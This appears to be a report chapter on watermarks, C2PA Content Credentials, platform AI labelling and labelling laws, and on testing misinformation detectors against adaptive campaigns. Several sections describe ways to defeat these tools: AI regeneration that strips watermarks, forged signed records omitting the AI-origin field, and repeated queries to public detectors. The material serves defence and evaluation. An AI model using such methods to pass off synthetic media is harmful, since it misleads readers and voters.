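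An image contains far more data than a short post, so the encoder has more room to repeat its signal. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) tested Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta that hides 256 bits in each picture. The detector recovered an average of 99.9% of the bits from unaltered pictures and at least 90.6% from every picture after a simulated screenshot, well above the detection threshold of 75%. Unmarked pictures matched about half the bits, as expected by chance.

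Those changes were ordinary, but watermarks also face deliberate attacks. Nemecek and colleagues cite a proof by Zhao and others that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks by redrawing the picture almost identically. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as possible.

Only 38% of the image generators in a survey cited by Nemecek and colleagues added an adequate watermark. For their own experiment, they used Stable Diffusion XL, an open model that comes with a watermark, and switched the watermark off.

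### What a Content Credential contains

Content Credentials are signed records attached to a file. The standard for them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft co-founded in 2021. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's basic unit, the manifest, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI.

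Suppose a reporter photographs a queue outside a polling station with a camera that supports the standard. The camera computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the image file and puts it in a manifest with details such as the camera model and the time. It then signs the manifest with a private key. An attached certificate identifies the key's holder, which may be the camera's maker rather than the reporter.

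A picture editor then crops the photograph. The editing program creates a second manifest, which records the crop, contains a hash of the new file and refers to the first manifest. The program signs it with its own company's key. Every later program that supports the standard can add another manifest in the same way.

A reader's viewing tool, called a validator, checks whether the signature matches the manifest, the certificate comes from an issuer on a trusted list, and the hash matches the file. It doesn't have the original picture to compare with the cropped one, so the reader has to trust that the editing program listed every change.

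A valid record also does not prove that the picture is honest. The reporter might have photographed the queue at a different polling station, or a year earlier with the camera's clock set wrong. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) state that trust in the content depends on how much you trust the signer.

### Files without a record

A picture may have no signed record of origin because nobody made one or because something removed it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip the record. Even when the record survives, a website that compresses the picture changes its bytes, so the recorded hash no longer matches.

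IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* shows that signed records of origin are still rare. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the press, examined 6,845 images in mid-2026, including some from news sites such as *The Kathmandu Post*, and found records in 15 of them (0.22%). Thirteen records were valid, one belonged to an image that had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate.

OpenAI had signed six of the 15 records, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. IPTC's four were all on its own website. No camera maker had signed any, although Leica had released the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023. The share had risen from 0.09% in May, but the numbers are too small to establish a trend.

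The survey can't distinguish images that lost their records from images that never had any. Publishers need software that preserves existing records. Photographers whose images never had records need new equipment or settings, and that change will take longer.

Young and colleagues propose using a watermark to recover signed records that have been stripped. The watermark contains an identification number that a validator uses to find a stored copy of the record. This works even after a screenshot, as long as the watermark survives and somebody maintains the store. How to run such stores, and whether to centralise them, still needs research.

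### Forged and misleading records

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) presents the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. The researchers checked mathematically what an attacker could do without breaking the cryptography. The standard is supposed to guarantee that validators can detect tampering with the record and with the protected parts of the file, but the researchers found that it meets neither goal. It also fails to meet three others that they consider essential: agreement on the time of signing, agreement between validators, and protection of the whole file.

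Validators, the programs that check signatures, may not tell users that an issuer has revoked, or cancelled, a certificate. Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another validator rejected it, but neither told the user about the revocation.

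The standard makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy. The only method it permits is one where the viewer's software queries an online service about a particular certificate, which can reveal what the viewer is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues propose letting validators download a list of revoked certificates instead, which would give viewers more privacy and still detect the Nikon forgery.

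They found other weaknesses as well:

- An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp, because the signed data doesn't refer to it.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location outside the protected part of the file, so that users can remove it. The researchers inserted a false location, and a validator displayed it without a warning.
- An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial validated in January 2025 but not a year later, although nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep certain election records for 22 months.

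Certification might not have caught these faults, because it relies largely on companies' own reports. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard include some of the changes the researchers suggested, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

A dishonest signer can create a misleading record without exploiting any of these weaknesses. Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 images, added Meta's watermark and attached signed records that described each picture as the product of an ordinary editing program. To do this, they changed the description and left out the field for AI origin, which the standard makes optional. When they submitted one of the images to the public Content Credentials Verify tool, it displayed the picture as human-edited. The tool warned that it didn't recognise the issuer of their homemade certificate, but a certificate from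 a recognised issuer would have avoided the warning.

The tool never looked for the watermark, which would have exposed the deception. The researchers therefore propose checking both together.

| Signed record | AI watermark | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No evidence either way |
| None | Found | Probably AI-made, history unknown |
| Valid, no mention of AI | None | Consistent with an ordinary photograph |
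| Valid, discloses AI | Found | Consistent with an AI-made image |
| Valid, no mention of AI | Found | Contradiction |

The joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. This is a best case, because they chose the watermark themselves and nobody tried to remove it. They also didn't test any genuine photographs with signed records. If an operator switches off the watermark before signing, the picture falls in the third row and looks like an ordinary photograph.

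Young and colleagues also warn that "reversal" attacks can mislead the check by making authentic pictures appear synthetic or synthetic ones appear authentic. For example, an operator who wants voters to dismiss a genuine photograph of a polling queue could use an AI tool to alter a patch of sky. The tool would add its watermark, which the operator could then present as proof that AI had made the whole picture. Showing readers which part the tool altered, as Young and colleagues recommend, would make this trick less convincing.

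### Records that platforms do not show

Indicator's March 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, tested how often five platforms label AI-generated content. A journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on each platform. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of this material, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

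IPTC traced many of these failures to incompatible formats. Meta's generator put the AI label in an ordinary metadata field, which Instagram apparently read but LinkedIn didn't. LinkedIn read C2PA records and labelled everything from Google and OpenAI. Pinterest read both kinds of label but missed Google's more complex C2PA records. IPTC recommends that AI companies use both formats, which seems an easy way to fix part of the problem.

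All the platforms except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025. But these tests used material from major companies, and nobody tried to remove the labels. Material from an operator trying to avoid labels would presumably have gone unlabeled far more often.

### Labelling laws in the EU and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI companies to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. People who publish deepfakes must also disclose them. About 190 organisations signed the accompanying code of practice, according to Anthropic, and 82 of them accepted the section that commits them to providing a detector.

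California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on the same day. ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act Arrives Alongside Europe's Article 50* reports that legislators had postponed it from January to match the EU's timetable. The Act covers publicly available AI systems with more than one million monthly users. Their developers must mark images, video and audio, and offer the public a free tool to check for the marks. Duties for large online platforms and for makers of recording devices such as cameras follow in 2027 and 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). State authorities can impose civil penalties, but private individuals can't sue. Washington State has passed similar rules that start on 1 February 2027 (Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* lists these and others).

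Early compliance was poor. For Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, journalists and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 large AI providers in August 2026. Seven providers appeared to have none. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

Public detectors also help people who want to remove watermarks. Young and colleagues warn that an attacker can alter a picture repeatedly and submit each version until the detector stops finding the mark, much as spammers tested messages on their own Hotmail accounts. They recommend that companies add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before opening a detector to the public. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how many checks a user can make. Journalists need these detectors, so such limits are better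 than keeping them private.

The laws will probably raise the share of honest AI content that carries a mark, but they can do much less about campaign operators who run an unmarked model on their own computers and have already decided to break the law.

### How far the comparison with e-mail goes

A dishonest signer of media can pass every check, just as a spammer can by authenticating a new domain. Many media signatures also identify the wrong party. An e-mail provider can attach complaints to the sender's domain, but a record signed by Adobe or Nikon may come from any of their millions of customers, and a platform can't sensibly distrust all of them because one lied. Signatures by publishers are more useful, since a newspaper can earn or lose a reputation under its own name.

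A missing record is almost useless as evidence of deception while so few honest files have one. Suppose 0.22% of honest images carry a record, the same share as in IPTC's sample, and no deceptive images do. A missing record then multiplies the odds of deception by only 1.002. If 98% of honest images and half the deceptive ones had records, a missing record would multiply the odds by 25. But the World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of a record can already reduce trust in a file, which would mostly hurt honest people with older phones.

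Critics and defenders of C2PA disagree mainly about how soon to rely on it. Nemecek and colleagues report that Locker, Heitzenrater and Helmus, in a 2025 commentary for the research organisation RAND, argued that a voluntary standard can't defend against misinformation by itself. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against using C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. But the US Department of Defense's *Content Credentials*, guidance from the National Security Agency and its partners in Australia, Canada and Britain, urges organisations to start preparing now. Microsoft's researchers also support adoption, but want public tools to show only results verified with high confidence.

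These positions can be reconciled. A newspaper can start signing its photographs today, which makes it harder for others to pass off altered copies as the newspaper's work. A court or an election office needs stronger guarantees, and should wait before relying on signatures until validators check for revoked certificates and give consistent results.

E-mail's history suggests that voluntary adoption of signed records will remain slow. E-mail authentication spread faster after the US government ordered its agencies to use it and Gmail required it from bulk senders. Large social networks could put similar pressure on publishers and AI companies, and California's rules for platforms may push the networks to do so. But Gmail could threaten to reject unauthenticated mail because most legitimate mail already passed authentication checks, whereas a network that rejected every picture without a signed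 record would lose nearly all its pictures. Requiring records only from political advertisers and large publishers would be closer to Gmail's rule for bulk senders.

Media also pass through many more hands than email does. A mail server usually checks a message within seconds of its arrival, but a discussion list can still break the signature by adding a footer. A news photograph may pass through an agency, several editors, a website and a messaging app, and somebody may need to verify it years later. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* reports that journalists and technologists at a June event found the standard hard to maintain through the whole process. One program that doesn't support the standard can break the chain, even if everybody involved is honest.

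Signed media records can reveal more about an anonymous source than e-mail authentication does. A whistleblower can open a free e-mail account under an invented name, and the message will pass authentication because the check covers only the provider's domain. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it on anonymously. Her editing software, which supports C2PA because her distributors require it, asked for her name, e-mail address and country during installation. The records it adds to her footage could identify her.

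The standard allows users to remove some sensitive details and asks software makers to make the record optional. But the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that a product can override these protections. A newsroom could reduce the risk to a source by checking the original record privately, removing the source's details and signing the published copy in its own name. Readers would then rely on the newsroom, as they do when it quotes an unnamed official. A witness who posts directly to a social network has no newsroom to vouch for the picture, and may have to give up anonymity to be believed.

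## Testing a tool against a campaign that adapts

Some of Hotmail's filtering techniques worked well on recorded mail but only briefly against live spammers. Detectors, watermarks and signed records could fail in the same way. Testers can predict how well a tool will hold up against a misinformation campaign only if they have people try to defeat the tool and give them time to learn.

Suppose a social network is choosing a detector before an election and expects a campaign of posts like the ones about the closed polling station.

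### The opponent and the threshold

The network should first write down which opponent the test represents, because a tool that stops a hobbyist may barely slow a government contractor. The description has to cover the opponent's goal, knowledge, budget and access to the detector. For example, the opponent wants 100,000 people in one city to see a false report that their polling station has closed. The opponent knows which company makes the detector but not what threshold it uses, has $20,000 and 300 accounts, and can see within an hour whether a post is still up.

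Attackers' access to the detector matters a great deal. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed far less padding once it could send test messages. The network could therefore run the test twice, once with attackers who see only which posts stay up and once with attackers who have their own copy of the detector. If the second group does much better, the tool depends on secrecy and the network should plan for a leak.

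The network should also fix the false positive rate before the attacks begin, because a developer could otherwise raise the detection rate later by accepting more false positives. Shill and Nandi used half of their unaltered human texts to set each detector's threshold at a 1% false positive rate, then tested it on the other half, where the detectors flagged 1.1% of texts in one collection and 0.9% in the other. An earlier benchmark, DetectRL, chose a new threshold for every kind of attack, so it could not show a rise in false positives.

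The honest posts in the test should resemble the network's real traffic, including in length. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, the detector RADAR caught 74% of machine-written texts instead of 24%, but at the same threshold it also flagged 61% of the human-written ones. The sample should also include genuine reports of closed polling stations, because removing those by mistake would do the most harm. The testers should alter some honest posts in the same ways the attackers alter theirs, such as by adding invisible characters, in case the detector is only recognising the alteration.

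### Material newer than the training data

Some of the test material should come from generators released after the developer trained the tool, because the campaign will have them too. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, trained a detector on webcam videos, some with swapped faces or altered mouths. It caught 98.7% of fakes made with the tools in its training data, but only 64.2% of fakes in a collection made months later. About half of the newer fakes were videos generated from a single photograph, a kind the first collection lacked, so the drop reflects a new method as well as better tools. Retraining worked best with new videos of at least 100 people, which gives a rough idea of how much a defender must collect to recover.

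*Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) uses a benchmark that orders 36 generators from 2017 to 2024 by release. Detectors are trained on older generators and tested on newer ones. In a similar set-up, *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) found that a fixed detector lost about 46% of its remaining advantage over guessing at each step. At that rate, an advantage of 40 percentage points would shrink to about six after three steps.

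A generator's age may matter less than how unfamiliar it is to the detector. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) compared 21 generators from 2016 to 2024 and found that newer ones tended to be harder to detect. After controlling for how well the detector performed on each generator, it found that release date had no significant further effect on how trustworthy the detector's scores were. With only 21 generators, it could easily have missed a modest effect. Testers should still use new generators but add some obscure older ones, which a campaign might choose because they are unfamiliar to the detector.

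### Several rounds, and whole campaigns

A single round of testing covers only the tricks that attackers thought of before they saw the tool. In each round of a longer test, the attackers post, see what survives and revise their methods, while the defender retrains the tool on the posts it caught. Later rounds should still include old attacks, because the simulated spammers in Dalvi's experiment returned to abandoned tricks as soon as the filter stopped penalising them.

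Attackers could also score well in a test by producing gibberish that evades the detector but convinces nobody. In *PeerReveal*, Li, Duarte and Li (2026) searched for ways to generate academic peer reviews that detectors would miss. To prevent this problem, they kept a method only if its reviews passed checks on quality and faithfulness to the source material. Training on hard examples produced by a small model raised their detector's score, which combines precision and detection rate across human, AI-rewritten and AI-generated reviews, from 70.5% to 82.4%. But they chose the final version of the detector using reviews made by the same methods as the test set, and no attacker then responded to the retrained detector.

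Scores for single posts can hide large differences between tools. Suppose two tools each catch 60% of the posts from the operator's 300 accounts. One catches 60% of every account's posts, so the network has evidence against all 300. The other catches everything from 180 accounts and nothing from the remaining 120, which can keep posting undetected. The network should also record how many of the accounts it found, how long that took and how many people saw the posts before then. A method that classifies groups of accounts needs its own false positive rate, measured on honest groups such as a residents' association whose members all share one link within minutes.

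Evidence about accounts may also stay useful longer than evidence about wording. Tang and colleagues found that when the Chinese bicycle brand's campaign stopped posting rankings, 16 of the 27 accounts posting the new formats had posted rankings for the brand the month before.

### Two tools over eight weeks

In this invented example, a campaign publishes 10,000 posts a week for eight weeks. Tool A catches 95% of them in the first week. The campaign's operator then finds a wording that the tool mostly misses, and it catches 30% from then on. Tool B relies on signals that are harder to change and catches 70% every week.

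| Campaign posts | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught in week 1 | 9,500 | 7,000 |
| Caught in each later week | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Caught in eight weeks | 30,500 (38%) | 56,000 (70%) |
| Missed in eight weeks | 49,500 | 24,000 |

A test on launch day would favour Tool A, but Tool B has caught more posts by the end of the second week. A would have to stay at 95% for about five weeks to match B over the whole campaign. A is still the better choice against a rumour started a few days before the vote, so the network has to decide how long a campaign it is preparing for.

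Tool A's warnings also become less reliable. Suppose the network carries 990,000 honest posts a week and each tool wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 990. In the first week, 91% of the posts that A flags belong to the campaign. After that only 75% do, although A's false positive rate hasn't changed. For tool B, the share is 88% in every week.

The ranking could change again if A's developer retrained it quickly. If each retraining took a week and the operator needed a week to evade the new version, A would alternate between 95% and 30% and average about 63%. If the operator needed two weeks each time, A would average 73% and overtake B. The test should record how long good performance lasts and how fast the defender recovers, because an average over eight weeks doesn't show whether faster retraining is worth paying for.

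The test should also record how much evasion costs the opponent. If each post costs the operator $1, mainly for accounts, a post that gets past A after the first week costs $1.43 and one that gets past B costs $3.33. If the wording that gets past B convinces only half as many readers, the operator is in effect paying $6.67 for the influence of one ordinary post. Testers can measure that loss of influence by comparing how volunteers respond to the two wordings, then telling them that the story was invented. Time may matter more than money to a wealthy sponsor, because money can't buy more time before an election.

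### What a signal costs to fake

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a general account of why some signals last. In its example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, and starts to admit pupils by the number of books their parents own. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with unread books, after which the number of books predicts little.

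The model is a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for accepting people, and a "Contestant", who sees the rule and may change his or her features before the Jury applies it. The Contestant receives 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. Changing features subtracts from this payoff, so the Contestant does it only if it leads to acceptance and subtracts less than 2. The Jury wants its verdicts to match what people were like before they changed anything.

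Suppose a school place is worth $2,000 to a family and books cost $5 each. The family will buy up to 399 books to get in. A rule that requires 400 more books than the family owns would stop them, but it would also exclude many good pupils.

If the cost of a change is a value for the new features minus a value for the old ones, the Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule. For costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable in the worst case. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a review, but removing a link to malicious software defeats the purpose of posting it. Their classifier did better than a standard one with even a small amount of gaming, and with costs that were only roughly right.

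Defenses against cheating may also burden honest people. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes a rule that would accept everyone with a score of at least 50 if nobody cheated. The Jury, which sets the rule, raises the bar to 52 to allow for cheating, so people who deserve acceptance with 50 or 51 have to spend money or effort to reach it. Similarly, a network that hides posts from accounts less than a year old would make campaigns more expensive, but it would also hide posts from honest newcomers.

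The basic model assumes that people know the rule perfectly and always respond in the best way. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) objects that real people sometimes put effort into changing their features in the wrong direction, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) also questions the assumption that people are fully rational. This is a good reason to use human attackers as well as simulated ones. The model's main lesson for testing, which doesn't depend on perfect rationality, is that attackers should report the cheapest way they found to fake each signal a detector uses and what they paid.

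### Testing watermarks and signed records

Tools that record a file's origin need four further measurements. The first is coverage, the share of honest files that have a record, because a missing record means little while most honest files lack one. Testers should then post the same signed files on each real platform and download them again, since a record that survives in the laboratory may not survive an upload. Suppose 30% of honest photographs have a record, 40% of those records survive posting, and the platform displays half of the surviving records. Readers would see a record on only 6% of honest photographs.

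To measure forgery, testers should give the attackers a budget to obtain a recognised certificate or a camera that will sign a false picture. They can then record how much the attackers spent, how many validators accepted the forgery, and how long those validators kept accepting it after the issuer revoked the certificate.

Finally, the testers should check what viewers conclude, because a technically correct label can still mislead. They could show people real and false pictures, with and without records, and ask whether the event happened as described. The set should include a genuine photograph with a valid signature and a false caption, to test whether the label makes people believe the caption. It should also include a genuine photograph without a record, to test whether people unfairly distrust it. NIST has announced a watermark challenge for 2026 that covers the technical part of such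 a test by evaluating embedding and detection.

### Evaluations with repeated rounds or real traffic

*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest existing model. Some teams built generators to write news summaries that would pass as human-written, and others built detectors. Generator teams had two rounds and detector teams had three, and both could follow their results on leaderboards. Some generators fooled most of the detectors. In one pairing, the detector rated nearly every machine-written summary as more human than the human-written ones.

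The detectors' scores improved from round to round, but not necessarily because the detectors learned. Each round used a different test set, and the number of outside detector teams fell from 11 to 8 to 6, so weaker teams may have left. One team supplied 92 of the 161 entries in the last round. The comparison between rounds also uses the area under the ROC curve instead of the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. The pilot left out text that people and AI had written together, and it did not score campaigns or the resources needed to evade detection.

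NIST's *GenAI* challenge for 2026 adds a measure of persuasiveness. A third group of teams writes prompts meant to produce either accurate text or misleading text that readers will believe. The detectors must estimate both whether a machine wrote each text and what share of the public would believe it. Organisers can then see whether the texts that evade detection also convince people. NIST scheduled a dry run for September and October 2026 but had not set dates for the main phases. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes a similar contest, in which one group builds detectors and another contributes texts disguised to evade them. Both contests test detection on individual texts, so they cannot show whether a defender would find the accounts behind a campaign.

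*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* describes a continuous competition, run by the company BitMind, in which participants earn rewards for producing or detecting fake images and videos. New generators can enter within hours. On images from generators missing from its training data, an early version of the detector achieved an area under the curve of 84.2%, and a later version achieved 90.2%. But on real and fake videos that had circulated on social media in 2024, the detector caught only 24% of the fakes at a false positive rate of 1%, although its area under the curve was 82.2%. BitMind tested its own product, and the tests covered single files, not campaigns.

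For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected more than 150,000 posts from X that had Community Notes, which are short corrections written by other users. Detectors became steadily worse at recognising AI-generated images as generators improved. The people who posted these images were not necessarily trying to evade the detectors, so the results are better evidence of the effect of newer generators than of deliberate evasion.

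About 60% of the misleading images and 76% of the videos were real but falsely described, so no AI detector could have caught them.

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) ran the detector Pangram on real campaign texts and treated the results as estimates subject to error. Since nobody knew for certain whether AI had written each text, the study could not measure how many AI-written texts Pangram had missed. A test in which attackers create the posts themselves avoids this problem.

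### Secrecy, query limits and live tests

Developers often keep detectors secret to make evasion harder. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can work out a detector's rules from its decisions. They accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, error rates and test results, but keep the exact weights and newest training examples private. People whose posts the network removed could then challenge the tool's record without receiving a guide to evading it.

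Query limits help only if they apply to groups of accounts. One of Lowd and Meek's attacks needed 3,083 test messages. At 100 checks a day, a single account would need a month, but an operator with 300 accounts could finish in a day by running 11 checks from each. Journalists and researchers need more checks than ordinary users, so the network could give them verified access.

Live tests are the most realistic, but nobody should test a detector by telling real voters that their polling station has closed. A network can avoid this by running the tool on live traffic without acting on its results, while the attackers' posts go only to volunteers or to a closed copy of the service. If a test has to reach the public system, the attackers can promote something harmless and fictitious, as Tang and colleagues did with their invented company.

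The network has to take part, because it controls the accounts and sees the traffic, but it shouldn't evaluate its own performance. An outside body could choose the attackers, hold the list of their accounts and publish the results, including failures. It would also need to set a stopping rule and keep the attackers' methods secret until the network has fixed the weaknesses.

### Claims without an agreed label

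Some posts make claims that even careful people disagree about. Testers who stage a campaign know exactly which accounts belong to it, so they can score whether the tool found those coordinated accounts and avoid ruling on the claims. This score measures how well the tool detects coordination, so the network would still need a separate reason to remove a post.

The testers could mark claims in real traffic as false, true or disputed and report precision as a range. If a tool flags 1,000 posts, of which 700 are false, 100 true and 200 disputed, its precision is between 70% and 90%. Leaving out the disputed posts would give 87.5% and hide the disagreement.

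Raters of Community Notes often fail to agree. X displays a note as helpful only if people with differing political views rate it helpful. In the data from Chrysidis and colleagues, only 28% to 36% of posts, depending on the type, received a note that raters agreed was helpful or unhelpful. The rate was highest for AI-generated videos, probably because raters can agree more easily on visible flaws than on a misleading caption. Some notes also cite chatbots such as Grok as evidence, so a test that used the notes as labels would partly measure whether a detector agrees with a chatbot.

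### The case for several layers of defence

*Disinformation 2.0 in the Age of AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that developers build and test defences against disinformation too much in isolation from one another. It proposes four layers of defence, as in computer security. Social networks would look for false content and automated accounts, and internet providers would block domains known for disinformation. Browsers and apps would check sources and warn people before they share a suspect story. Users would learn to recognise manipulation before they encounter it. The layers would share information, so a social network could flag a doubtful video for closer checking on the user's device.

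The column cites spam as a precedent. The history of filtering partly supports this, because combined filters made spammers satisfy several conditions at once. If four layers each stopped half of a campaign's posts independently, only about 6% would get through all four. But if every layer used the same AI detector, the later ones would catch nothing that the first had missed. The column therefore recommends layers that examine different aspects of disinformation. It also acknowledges that many of the proposed methods are not yet in use.

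False alarms also add up. Four independent layers that each blocked 1% of honest posts would together block almost 4%. If internet providers were one of the layers, they would have to block whole domains, because they usually can't see individual posts on an encrypted site. Early e-mail blocklists cut off innocent senders in much the same way. Somebody would also have to decide which domains to block, and those decisions would affect people who had never agreed to that authority.

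Sharing information between layers creates further risks. According to the column, some of its measures could intrude on users' privacy, though techniques such as encrypted computation could limit this. An operator could also poison the system by using many devices to report honest stories as false.

Layers still seem worthwhile when they use different evidence, such as account histories at one layer and signed records at another. The network can check this by repeating the eight-week test with a different layer switched off each time. If switching off the browser warnings doesn't increase the number of people who see the campaign, the network can drop the warnings and spare its users the false alarms.
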